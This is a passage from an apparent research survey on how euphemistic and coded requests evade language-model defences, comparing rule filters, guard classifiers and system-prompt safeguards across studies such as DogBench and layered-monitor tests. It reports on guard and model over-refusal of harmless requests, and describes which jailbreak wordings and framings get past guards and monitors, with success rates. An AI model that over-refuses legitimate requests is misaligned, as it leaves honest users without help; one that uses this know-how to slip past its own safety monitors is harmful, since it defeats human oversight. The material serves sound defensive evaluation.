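| Model | h₁ | h₀ | Harmful replies if d = 0.5 | Harmful replies if d = 0.9 |
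|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses what it decodes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Often helps with what it decodes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 17.5% | 23.5% |

For the accounts request, h₀ is close to zero, because a model that takes "tidy the books" literally gives a forger little useful help. Dogwhistles are different because the model's text can carry the coded message. A model that takes "international bankers" literally can still write a speech that antisemitic readers understand in the coded sense.

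Some cases fit neither explanation. A model may know that "tidy the books" can mean forgery and still assume the innocent meaning, as an accountant might. This is often the right choice when there is no other evidence about the user.

There is some evidence that models recognise harm and refuse requests through separate processes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their internal activations. *HARC* (2026) compares these directions layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they diverge most in the late layers, and the researchers found a similar structure in five model families. The researchers suggest that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the model has registered the harm. A model could therefore plausibly recognise the harm in a euphemistic request and still fail to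 refuse, but these measurements do not show how often euphemisms cause this.

### Recognising euphemisms

In 2022, research teams competed in a shared task on euphemism detection that used sentences from the corpus of Gavidia and colleagues. The organisers marked a potentially euphemistic term in each sentence, and a program had to decide whether it was used euphemistically or literally. *EUREKA* (Keh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning system, which achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.881. About 70 per cent of the training examples were euphemistic, and with that mix a program that always answered "euphemistic" would score about 0.41.

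The programs had seen many of the test terms during training. In *Exploring Euphemism Detection in Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Settings*, Keh (2022) removed those terms from the training data, and the F1 score of RoBERTa-large, a small language model, fell from 0.836 to 0.740. Adding three training examples of each term raised it to 0.825. GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.507 without examples and 0.617 with three.

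These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The task was also easier than decoding euphemisms, because a program could correctly label "between jobs" as euphemistic without identifying that it means "unemployed".

What a model learns about euphemisms in one language carries over unevenly to another. Biyik and colleagues trained XLM-R, a small multilingual model, on euphemisms in English or Turkish and tested it on both. The table gives F1 scores for terms that have a counterpart in the other language.

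| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Scores for individual subjects varied even more, though some subjects had very few examples. After training on Turkish, the model scored about 0.36 on English employment terms and missed "between jobs". After training on English, it scored 0.90 on Turkish employment terms with no English counterpart but only 0.48 on those with one. Biyik and colleagues attribute the higher score to the labels, because 82 per cent of the examples without a counterpart were euphemistic and the English-trained model tended to answer "euphemistic" anyway.

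GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, also called terms euphemistic more often than the annotators did, by 10 to 18 percentage points. It reached an average F1 of 0.75 without special training. An assistant that read requests this way would find hidden meanings in some that have none.

*Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose what a euphemism stood for from a list of 33 meanings for drugs, 9 for weapons or 12 for sexuality. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 33, 17 and 42 per cent of cases respectively. It recognised "weed" as marijuana almost every time, but in a sentence about vendors of "ice", meaning methamphetamine, it took the word to mean frozen water. Some of the test items are doubtful, such as one that gives "long gun" as the correct meaning of "porn", so even a well-informed model might not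 score 100 per cent.

GPT-4o refused the whole task, and Llama 2 refused the parts about weapons and sexuality. Sensitive words in the task may have triggered these refusals, even though it asked only for an interpretation. The refusals are therefore not evidence that either model could not interpret the terms.

Newer models are very good at recognising established drug slang. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 160 tweets containing ambiguous words such as "smack" and "blues". Half of the tweets were about opioids. The models classified 90 to 100 per cent of the 160 tweets correctly.

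The researchers then replaced every slang word, in both halves of the set, with a Pokémon name to imitate slang too new for any model to have learned. Average recall fell to 0.587, but the models still recognised about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets from context alone. Average precision was 0.981, so they raised very few false alarms.

A current model that complies with a request using well-known English drug slang therefore probably understood the slang. If the slang is new, the model may not have understood it. However, Carpenter and colleagues told the models to look for references to opioids and to reason step by step. An assistant given an ordinary request has no such instructions, so it may understand fewer terms than these results suggest.

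### Dogwhistles, old and new

A model can detect a dogwhistle in a sentence without being able to explain it. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested several models and 62 crowd workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
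| Decide whether a dogwhistle is present | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| Define it | 47.3 | 54.6 | 73.5 |

Both models are now several generations old, but it still matters that they were worse at defining coded terms than at noticing them. A model that detects something suspicious but can't define the term has less information for deciding whether to refuse.

Performance also depends on the prompt. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes earlier work in which a model explained dogwhistles better when the prompt defined the concept. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues gave three language models a taxonomy of ways people disguise meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the models detected coded language better with this taxonomy than with any of four others or with none. A model may therefore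 be able to interpret a coded term but not do so until the prompt directs it to hidden meanings.

Such help may not be enough in every language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* reports that even strong models often failed to detect coded language in Chinese reviews. The paper defines coded language narrowly, so it is better evidence about altered spelling than about dogwhistles.

New dogwhistles are harder to find than established ones. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) gave programs a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection of posts and had them search for the rest. They also built EarShot, which retrieves posts similar to those containing known dogwhistles and extracts candidate terms from the retrieved posts. The table gives F0.5 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall, with more weight on precision.

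| Collection | Best earlier method | EarShot |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts that all contain a dogwhistle | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Gab, a platform where dogwhistles are frequent | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitter, where most posts are harmless | 2.5 | 4.6 |

One version of EarShot prompted Llama-3.1-8B directly for the dogwhistles in the Twitter posts. It found 60 per cent of the listed terms, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its suggestions were on the list. The systems tended to find older terms, such as "illegal aliens", and to miss recent ones, such as "jogger", whose coded use dates from 2020.

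The missing terms were new to the search system, but its language models may have been trained on the published glossary, which would inflate the scores. But searching millions of posts is much harder than interpreting a term in a single request, and the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. The low scores are good evidence that word lists will miss new coinages, but weaker evidence about whether a current assistant would understand one.

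### DogBench

Recognition tests do not measure how a model responds to a request containing a coded term. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced DogBench, which comes closer to measuring this. The researchers wrote 50 prompt templates, each with a gap for a noun phrase. One template asks for an editorial supporting whatever fills the gap, another for a joke about it, and another for a story whose main character opposes it.

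Filling the gap with 223 dogwhistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary produced 11,150 coded prompts. For comparison, filling it with 118 terms from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words, produced 5,900 openly toxic prompts. Ten models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each reply as a refusal, harmless or harmful. People who checked 500 of the replies agreed with its labels in 92.6 per cent of cases.

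On average, 16.70 per cent of replies to coded prompts were harmful, compared with 3.83 per cent of replies to toxic prompts. These averages match the per-model results only if Qwen3-32B is excluded. With all ten models, they would be 17.42 and 3.86 per cent, so the exclusion makes little difference.

| Model | Harmful replies, coded prompts | Harmful replies, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 11.76% | 2.53% |
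| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.69% | 1.54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.09% | 3.09% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.17% | 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.99% | 3.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.78% | 5.80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 18.44% | 3.43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.75% | 4.37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.93% | 4.17% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.59% | 7.90% |

The larger models were no safer on coded prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave more harmful replies than the 8-billion version, and the larger Qwen2.5 gave slightly more than the smaller one. On toxic prompts, the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen2.5 did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality of safety training matters more than model size.

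The researchers also labelled each template by its stance towards the term.

| Stance of the prompt | Coded prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 21.25% | 4.12% |
| Neutral | 15.29% | 3.88% |
| Against | 13.50% | 3.41% |

Both explanations fit this pattern, because a speech in favour of a dogwhistle can spread its hidden meaning whether or not the model has decoded it. The labels also don't always show which text is harmful. If the term names a group, as "illegal aliens" does, the text opposing it is the hostile one. This may be one reason prompts against the coded terms still produced harmful replies 13.50 per cent of the time.

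Requests for humour led to harmful replies most often in both sets, averaging 21.54 per cent for coded prompts and 9.62 per cent for toxic ones. Requests for opinions did so least often, at 11.75 and 0.90 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat hostile jokes as acceptable creative writing.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The judge had different instructions for the two sets. For a coded prompt, it received the term's hidden meaning and counted a reply as harmful if, given that meaning, the reply justified or normalised hostile attitudes. A reply that looked innocent could therefore count as harmful. For a toxic prompt, the judge received only the term and looked for explicit harm, though its instructions also covered replies that normalise harmful attitudes, so some mild endorsement may have counted there too.

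This difference could matter a lot, because nearly all the harm in replies to coded prompts was implicit. Liu and colleagues give a full breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reply to a coded prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 24.01% |
| Harmless | 59.21% |
| Implicitly harmful | 16.45% |
| Explicitly harmful | 0.33% |

The same model gave harmful replies to 5.80 per cent of toxic prompts. Counting only explicit harm for coded prompts would make them appear much safer than toxic ones, but it would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because the 5.80 per cent may include mild endorsement. Scoring both sets again with the same instructions would give a better estimate of the gap.

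Besides being less openly hostile than the other list, the coded list includes ordinary subjects of political debate, such as "school choice", "property rights", "cut taxes" and "Federal Reserve". Most people who ask for a speech in favour of school choice want exactly that, and a model that refused them would be over-refusing. Yet a judge that recognises the hidden meaning might label an ordinary speech on the subject as implicitly harmful.

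The toxic prompts are less natural as requests, because few people would ask for an editorial in favour of an insult. Liu and colleagues chose toxic terms aimed at similar groups, but they did not pair each dogwhistle with an explicit equivalent, and the paper does not list the toxic terms. A closer test would put each dogwhistle and a plain statement of its hidden meaning into the same template.

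The published percentages also appear to come from only a sample of the prompts. The opinion category has a single neutral template, and every model's harmful share on its coded prompts is 0, 2.78 or 5.56 per cent. These shares match 0, 1 and 2 out of 36, and no whole number out of 223 gives 2.78 per cent. The toxic results similarly fit a sample of about 35 terms.

If each model answered about 1,800 coded prompts rather than 11,150, the 0.9-percentage-point difference between the two Qwen2.5 models could easily be chance. The 3-point difference between the two Llamas would be borderline, because replies about the same term are not independent. The gap between coded and toxic prompts is far too large and consistent to be chance, though it could still come from the scoring or the choice of terms.

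Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with a setting that makes its replies less random, and again found more harm with coded prompts. However, the toxic results in this check match the main results for Llama-3.1-70B to two decimal places in all four categories. This looks like a copying error, so the check adds little evidence.

Even a large, real gap would not show which step failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may give more harmful replies because they decode more of the terms, but they did not measure decoding. One of their templates asks the model to explain the term's implicit meaning, so the replies could have shown which dogwhistles each model knew, but the judge scored them only for harm.

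GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably know many more dogwhistles than Llama-3.1-8B, so they should have produced clearly smaller shares of harmful replies if decoding failure were the main cause. Their shares were 15.17 and 18.44 per cent, compared with 16.78 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This is moderate evidence against decoding failure as the main cause. It is weaker evidence for refusal failure, because some of the replies counted as harmful may be ordinary political writing that the models had no good reason to refuse.

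The results are also hard to apply to the accounts request. DogBench asks for speeches, jokes and stories, and a model can write one that the judge counts as harmful without understanding the coded term. To help a forger, a model usually has to give practical advice on forgery, which it is unlikely to do by accident.

### Measuring the two failures separately

A model may give few harmful replies because it understands requests poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 replies in Chinese and Hindi, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0 per cent were genuine refusals, while 51.5 per cent were deflections over language or failed attempts to answer. Among larger and commercial models, refusals made up 70.4 to 90.9 per cent of the non-harmful replies, depending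 on the language.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses a judge that scores recognition and refusal separately. The table applies that scheme to a user who asks for help to "tidy the books", meaning to forge accounts.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply shows that the model recognised the harm | Informed refusal | Refusal failure, such as advice on backdating invoices with a warning about fraud |
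| Reply shows no such recognition | Blind refusal | Decoding failure, such as advice on sorting receipts |

Most safety tests count a refusal as a success even if the model doesn't understand why the request is harmful, but such a model may also refuse to help an honest bookkeeper. The scheme, however, can misjudge replies that contain no warning. If a model recognised the fraud but explained how to backdate invoices without mentioning it, the judge would wrongly record that the model had missed the harm.

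Asking the model directly can catch such cases. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first predicts whether it would refuse a request and rates the harm from 1 to 5. The researchers then send the same request in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of its prediction, and record its response. They used 300 requests on ten topics, including fraud, with two paraphrases of each.

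A version for euphemisms could use matched pairs of requests, such as "falsify the accounts" and "tidy the books", with enough context to make the harmful aim clear. If a model rated both requests as harmful but still helped with the euphemistic one, it would have understood the request and failed to refuse. If it rated only the explicit request as harmful, that would suggest it had not decoded the euphemism. Asking about harm could itself prompt the model to look for a hidden meaning, much as defining "dogwhistle" improved decoding, so this test would probably underestimate how often models miss euphemisms in ordinary use.

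## The three defences compared, alone and in layers

The three defences process different text and respond to different features of it, so each tends to make a different kind of mistake on the request "help me tidy the books before the audit".

| Defence | What it reads | What triggers it | Typical miss on euphemism | Typical false alarm | Added cost per message | What the evidence mostly concerns |
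|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | The characters of the message | A listed phrase or pattern, or a total above a threshold | "Tidy the books" matches nothing on the list | A trainee auditor's question that contains "falsify the accounts" | About 2 milliseconds, plus staff time to update the lists | Prompt injection and altered spelling |
| Guard classifier | The request, the reply or both, sometimes with earlier turns | A harm score above a cut-off | Mild words pull the score below the cut-off | A harmless question with alarming words | About 20 to 430 milliseconds for many guards, several seconds for a large reasoning model | Jailbreak templates, contextual framing and coded terms |
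| System-prompt safeguard | The whole context, through the main model | The main model's own judgement that the request is harmful | The model takes "tidy" literally, or recognises the fraud and helps anyway | A refusal to explain how people falsify accounts | A few extra tokens, or about 7 seconds if the model first writes out the user's intention | Personas, fictional framing and ciphers |

The euphemism misses in this table are mostly inferred from how each defence works, because few researchers have tested mild wording on its own. The overhead figures were measured on different machines and with messages of different lengths, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

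In a small test, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared a rule filter with a system prompt defence in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They sent 20 jailbreaks to each of two open models. Half used personas and half used encoding or other obfuscation. Without a defence, 50 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral-7B. A filter with nine regular expressions lowered this to 35 per cent, and a self-reminder in the system prompt lowered it to 10 per cent. The self-reminder also lowered success against Llama-3.1-8B from 45 to 5 per cent.

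Niloy and Rahaman rightly call these results provisional. Their judge counted most replies as successes unless they contained a listed refusal phrase, and the list missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. In their wider set of 250 prompts, at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals, so the 45 per cent baseline is probably too high. They also did not measure how many harmless requests the self-reminder made the models refuse.

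### Guardrails on the same attacks

Wang and colleagues also ran a much larger comparison in their *SoK* survey, the source of the formal condition for getting past a guardrail. They put guardrails around two open models, Llama-3-8B, which has fairly strong refusal training, and Vicuna-13B, which has little, and attacked them with nine kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm and detail, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

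The table gives averages over the nine attacks. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail let through, regardless of how the model responded.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Pass rate, Llama-3 | Attack success, Llama-3 | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Request | 95.8% | 23.9% | 57.0% |
| Llama Guard | Request | 70.4% | 22.7% | 50.6% |
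| Llama Guard | Request and reply | | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Request | 59.7% | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | Request | 35.2% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard | Request and reply | | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Request | 28.0% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner | Request and reply | | 14.1% | 19.2% |

The table omits pass rates for guards that check the reply. For those guards, Wang and colleagues count only undetected harmful replies, so the pass rate equals the attack success rate and can't be compared with the pass rate of a guard that sees only the request.

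The perplexity filter had almost no effect on Llama-3, much as in the "Breaking the Assumptions" audit. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best on both models. However, it used the most memory, and its request-checking version was among the slowest guardrails tested. Most of the others added no more than half a second of delay.

WildGuard raised fewer false alarms when it checked the reply as well as the request. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, its false positive rate fell from above 10 per cent to below 5 per cent.

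Of the nine attacks, DrAttack comes closest to semantic packaging. It replaces words with synonyms, but it also splits the request into parts, so it does not test euphemism alone. Llama Guard, given only the request, let through 84 per cent of these attacks on Llama-3 and 85 per cent on Vicuna. The attacks then succeeded 10 per cent of the time against Llama-3 and 65 per cent against Vicuna.

The guard performed almost identically in the two systems, so the difference came from the models. Without a guard, DrAttack succeeded 10 per cent of the time against Llama-3 and 78 per cent against Vicuna. On Llama-3, Llama Guard flagged 16 per cent of the attacks without lowering the success rate, presumably because the model would have refused those requests anyway.

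Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a composite score that averages attack success, pass rate, delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, ranks first largely because it is fast and uses little memory, even though it let through 94 per cent of DrAttack prompts on Llama-3. An operator worried about reworded requests would do better to look at the separate rates than at the composite score.

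*DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four guardrails on 1,879 plain harmful prompts and ten transformed versions of each. The two best detected 82 and 77 per cent of the plain prompts, but their detection fell by 24 and 37 per cent on the transformed ones.

### Filters in a full pipeline

Many jailbreak studies attack a model without filters, although deployed systems often have filters before and after the model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection filters add when they check both the prompt and the reply.

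The team collected 417 harmful prompts from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten jailbreak methods and tested six filters. ReNeLLM, the method closest to semantic packaging, rewrites a request and places it inside an innocent-looking task. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time against GPT-4o with no filter. The table shows four of the six filters.

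| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | ReNeLLM attacks on GPT-4o that passed both checks | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 39% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 3% | 0.03 s |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 1% | 7.22 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.22 s |

An attack that a filter blocks cannot succeed, so the share of attacks that passed both checks is an upper limit on the success rate. Llama Guard therefore reduced ReNeLLM's success rate from 76 per cent to at most 3 per cent, with a modest number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that success rates on bare models can greatly overstate the risk from a complete system.

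The paper's broader finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, is much weaker because Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt as well as every plain harmful one. Its detections therefore don't help tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues, however, found that Prompt Guard's false positive rate was close to that of WildGuard's reply-checking version. The results may differ because Xin and colleagues counted Prompt Guard's "injection" label as harmful along with its "jailbreak" label. An operator could get either result from the same classifier, depending on the settings.

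The most accurate filter, o3, may also be too expensive. At the reported price of $0.0096 per message, filtering 100,000 messages would cost $960, and users would wait several seconds longer for each reply.

Llama Guard's good results may not carry over to new wording. Xin and colleagues link to Llama Guard 3 8B, which scored poorly in Young's tests, especially on new prompts. All of their prompts start from public benchmarks, and ReNeLLM's rewriting includes misspelling and partial translation, which may look suspicious and which a fluent euphemism lacks. At least one cell of the results is also wrong. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard supposedly flagged 92 per cent of requests while 21 per cent passed both checks, though at most 8 per cent could have.

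The filters' false alarms included harmless prompts that mentioned bombs or the Nazi party in a historical context.

### The Four-Checkpoint tests

One comparison, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, February 2026), reports a separate result for euphemism. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 81 harmful requests from public collections and applied 13 techniques to most of them, which gave 3,312 tests including the plain requests.

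The researchers sorted the techniques by the kind of check each is expected to evade. A literal check looks for harmful words or patterns, and an intent-level check assesses the purpose. Either kind can be applied to the input or the output, so there are four checkpoints.

Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each reply from 0, a full refusal, to 3, a full answer with extensive harmful detail. The severity-weighted success rate is

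weighted success = (1/n) × Σ (gradeᵢ ÷ 3),

where n is the number of replies. A refusal that still gives away some details therefore adds one third of a success. Over all the tests, the weighted rate was 52.7 per cent, while only 22.6 per cent of replies were full answers.

| Checkpoint | Technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
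| Input, literal | Altered spelling | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Input, literal | Splitting the text within one message | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Input, literal | Euphemism | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |
| Input, intent | Contextual framing, four kinds | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output, literal | Abstract formats and softened replies | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output, intent | Questions about detecting or investigating the harm | 82% | 80% | 78% |

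Averaged over the three models, weighted success was 13 per cent for literal input checks, 60 per cent for intent-level input checks, 72 per cent for literal output checks and 79 per cent for intent-level output checks.

Euphemism was more effective than the 13 per cent average suggests. Altered spelling and splitting did worse than plain requests, and Claude's replies sometimes pointed out the trick, but euphemism raised the average from about 12 to 22 per cent. On GPT-5, the increase is equivalent to 22 of the 81 replies each moving up by one grade. Contextual framing had a far larger effect, which fits the finding by Mishra and colleagues that giving persuasive reasons avoids refusals better than changing words.

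This is some of the most direct evidence on euphemistic requests, but it is limited. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju drew the euphemisms from a dictionary, and their published examples are formal terms that still make clear the act is unauthorised. A milder phrase like "tidy the books" might avoid more refusals, or the model might take it literally and give a less harmful answer. The increase appeared in all three models, but most replies come from a single run, and its size is uncertain because there were only 81 requests. The tests also included no harmless requests, so they don't show how often the models refuse honest users.

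Dhahbi and Thimmaraju inferred the checkpoints solely from the replies to requests they sent through the providers' public interfaces, so they could not observe whether a separate filter existed at each stage. A high score at an "output check" could mean that a filter failed or that the provider had none. The researchers call the four-part pipeline a useful abstraction, since refusal training affects every stage at once.

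The output figures also combine two effects, because the techniques aimed at output checks contain the framing aimed at input checks as well. Many requests in the final group ask for information with an obvious defensive use. An auditor who asks how investigators detect falsified accounts, for example, needs a detailed answer, but the judge could grade that answer as a serious leak because it had the category of harm without the original request. The 79 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the models gave dangerous help.

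### Who produced the refusal

When a guarded system refuses a request, the refusal may come from the guardrail or from the model. Most published safety figures combine the two. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can separate them using replies already stored from the experiment.

A guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the model never sees the request. The evaluator first counts replies that match this message exactly. A judge then counts the refusals among the remaining replies, which must come from the model. The guardrail's share is

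guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals).

In the earlier example of a system with one classifier, the classifier flagged 70 of the 100 harmful requests and the model declined another 18, so the classifier accounted for about 80 per cent of the 88 refusals. Counting the classifier's refusals requires an exact text match, because a search for similar wording would also count some of the model's own refusals.

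Zhang and colleagues applied this method to WildGuard placed in front of two open models that accept both images and text. Each condition used 100 harmful prompts.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
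| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition can't occur in a deployed system, because a guard never receives the plain version of a disguised request. It can occur in an experiment if the evaluator passes the guard the wrong text. Zhang and colleagues found released test code that stores the plain and disguised requests side by side, which makes this mistake easy, but the only actual case they identify is in their own measurements.

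The same error could make a guard appear to detect euphemisms. If an evaluator sent the model "tidy the books" but gave the guard the benchmark's description, "falsify the accounts", the guard would get credit for detecting a euphemism it was not given.

The share of attacks a guardrail blocks also overstates its effect, because a guard that runs first blocks some requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the second condition, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

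To measure the guard classifier's effect, the evaluator has to run the same requests without it. Suppose the model in the earlier example would refuse 75 of the 100 harmful requests by itself and answer 25. With the classifier, the model answers 12. The classifier blocked 70 requests but prevented only 13 harmful answers.

Testing the defences on harmless requests is just as important. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the configuration that scored best for safety on Google's Gemini models also refused 74 to 100 per cent of comparable harmless requests.

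This method cannot separate the effect of a system-prompt safeguard from that of refusal training, which would still require a run without the safety instructions. It also depends on knowing the provider's fixed message, which outsiders may not know. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Hackett and Garraghan used timing, status codes and style to distinguish guardrail blocks from model refusals, with an F1 score of 0.98. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju did not try to distinguish them, so their euphemism result describes each provider's whole system.

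### What another layer adds

Suppose an operator has three layers and each misses 30 per cent of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7 per cent. If all three layers miss the same requests, 30 per cent still get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. For two layers that read the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

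p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two layers that each miss 30 per cent, the joint rate is 9 per cent if ρ is 0, 19.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and 30 per cent if ρ is 1.

The layers' misses can be correlated even if no layer influences another, because some requests are harder to detect. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 harmful requests, 75,000 are openly worded and 25,000 are euphemistic. Each layer misses 10 per cent of the open requests and 90 per cent of the euphemistic ones, so each again misses 30 per cent overall. Within each group, the layers' misses are independent.

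| Layers | Open requests missed | Euphemistic requests missed | Total missed | Total expected if all misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7,500 | 22,500 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Two | 750 | 20,250 | 21,000 | 9,000 |
| Three | 75 | 18,225 | 18,300 | 2,700 |

Three layers would let through 18,300 requests, nearly all of them euphemistic. An operator who knew only the 30 per cent figure would expect 2,700. A test set made up mostly of open requests could hide this problem.

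Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for such correlations in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, a safety prompt and a filter for improbable text. They used an automated search that combined harmful requests with fluent framing sentences and adapted the result to each safeguard. They then compared which of 100 harmful tasks got past each one.

When the researchers ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, the two sets of successful tasks had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from this. Among pairs without the guard model, 71 per cent of the association disappeared once they allowed for how easily each task succeeded without any defence. This is consistent with the invented example, except that the difficulty here came from the task, not its wording. The correlation is also not quite the ρ in the formula,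 because each safeguard faced a differently worded prompt.

The guard model cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 per cent, while the safety prompt had no clear effect. The full stack of seven layers therefore protected against this attack about as well as the guard model alone. The guard model was weaker against a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, and let through 19 per cent.

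Extra layers can also block more honest users. If three layers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143,

or about 14 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the separate safeguards that their full stack would refuse 60 per cent of harmless test prompts. It refused 83 per cent.

Buying layers from different companies does not guarantee that they fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that when models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they agree most of the time. It also examines whether fixed rules and language-model checks on AI agents' actions fail independently, but the result depended on how the researchers labelled the cases, and they leave the question open.

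A rule can be a valuable extra layer if the harm has a fixed form. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a rule-based filter on the output stopped every leak of hidden secrets in 15,000 attacks. A filter can search for a secret because the operator knows the exact text. Layers that relied on the model could not stop every leak, but combining them limited the worst leak to a severity of 0.10, from 0.9 or more for each alone.

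Advice on falsifying accounts has no such fixed text, so an output word list would probably help much less. But an accounting firm could put a rule in its ledger software that blocks backdated entries unless a second person approves them. That rule would apply to an assistant's changes however the user worded the request, although it would not stop the assistant from giving advice.

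## Why the three defences fail on the same wording

In the invented example above, the three layers together still missed most of the euphemistic requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a similar overlap in real monitors. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, stating the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Karne then gave each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once.

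The table gives the share of requests the model answered and the share each monitor flagged. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts.

| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B answers | 52.6% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard flags | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard flags | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard flags | 59% | 74% | 76% |
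| Latent Guard flags | 44% | 72% | 87% |

The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was milder. The four text guards (the first four monitors in the table) each let through between 153 and 321 of these. With false positives held at 1 per cent overall, a stack of seven monitors let through 184, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone.

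These indirect requests resemble "tidy the books" more than most jailbreaks do, though an indirect request need not contain a euphemism. Karne did not test a word list.

Four causes probably contribute to the three defences failing on the same wording. The defences respond to openly harmful words, safety training covers fewer kinds of wording than models can interpret, vocabulary changes over time, and some texts do not reveal what the sender wants.

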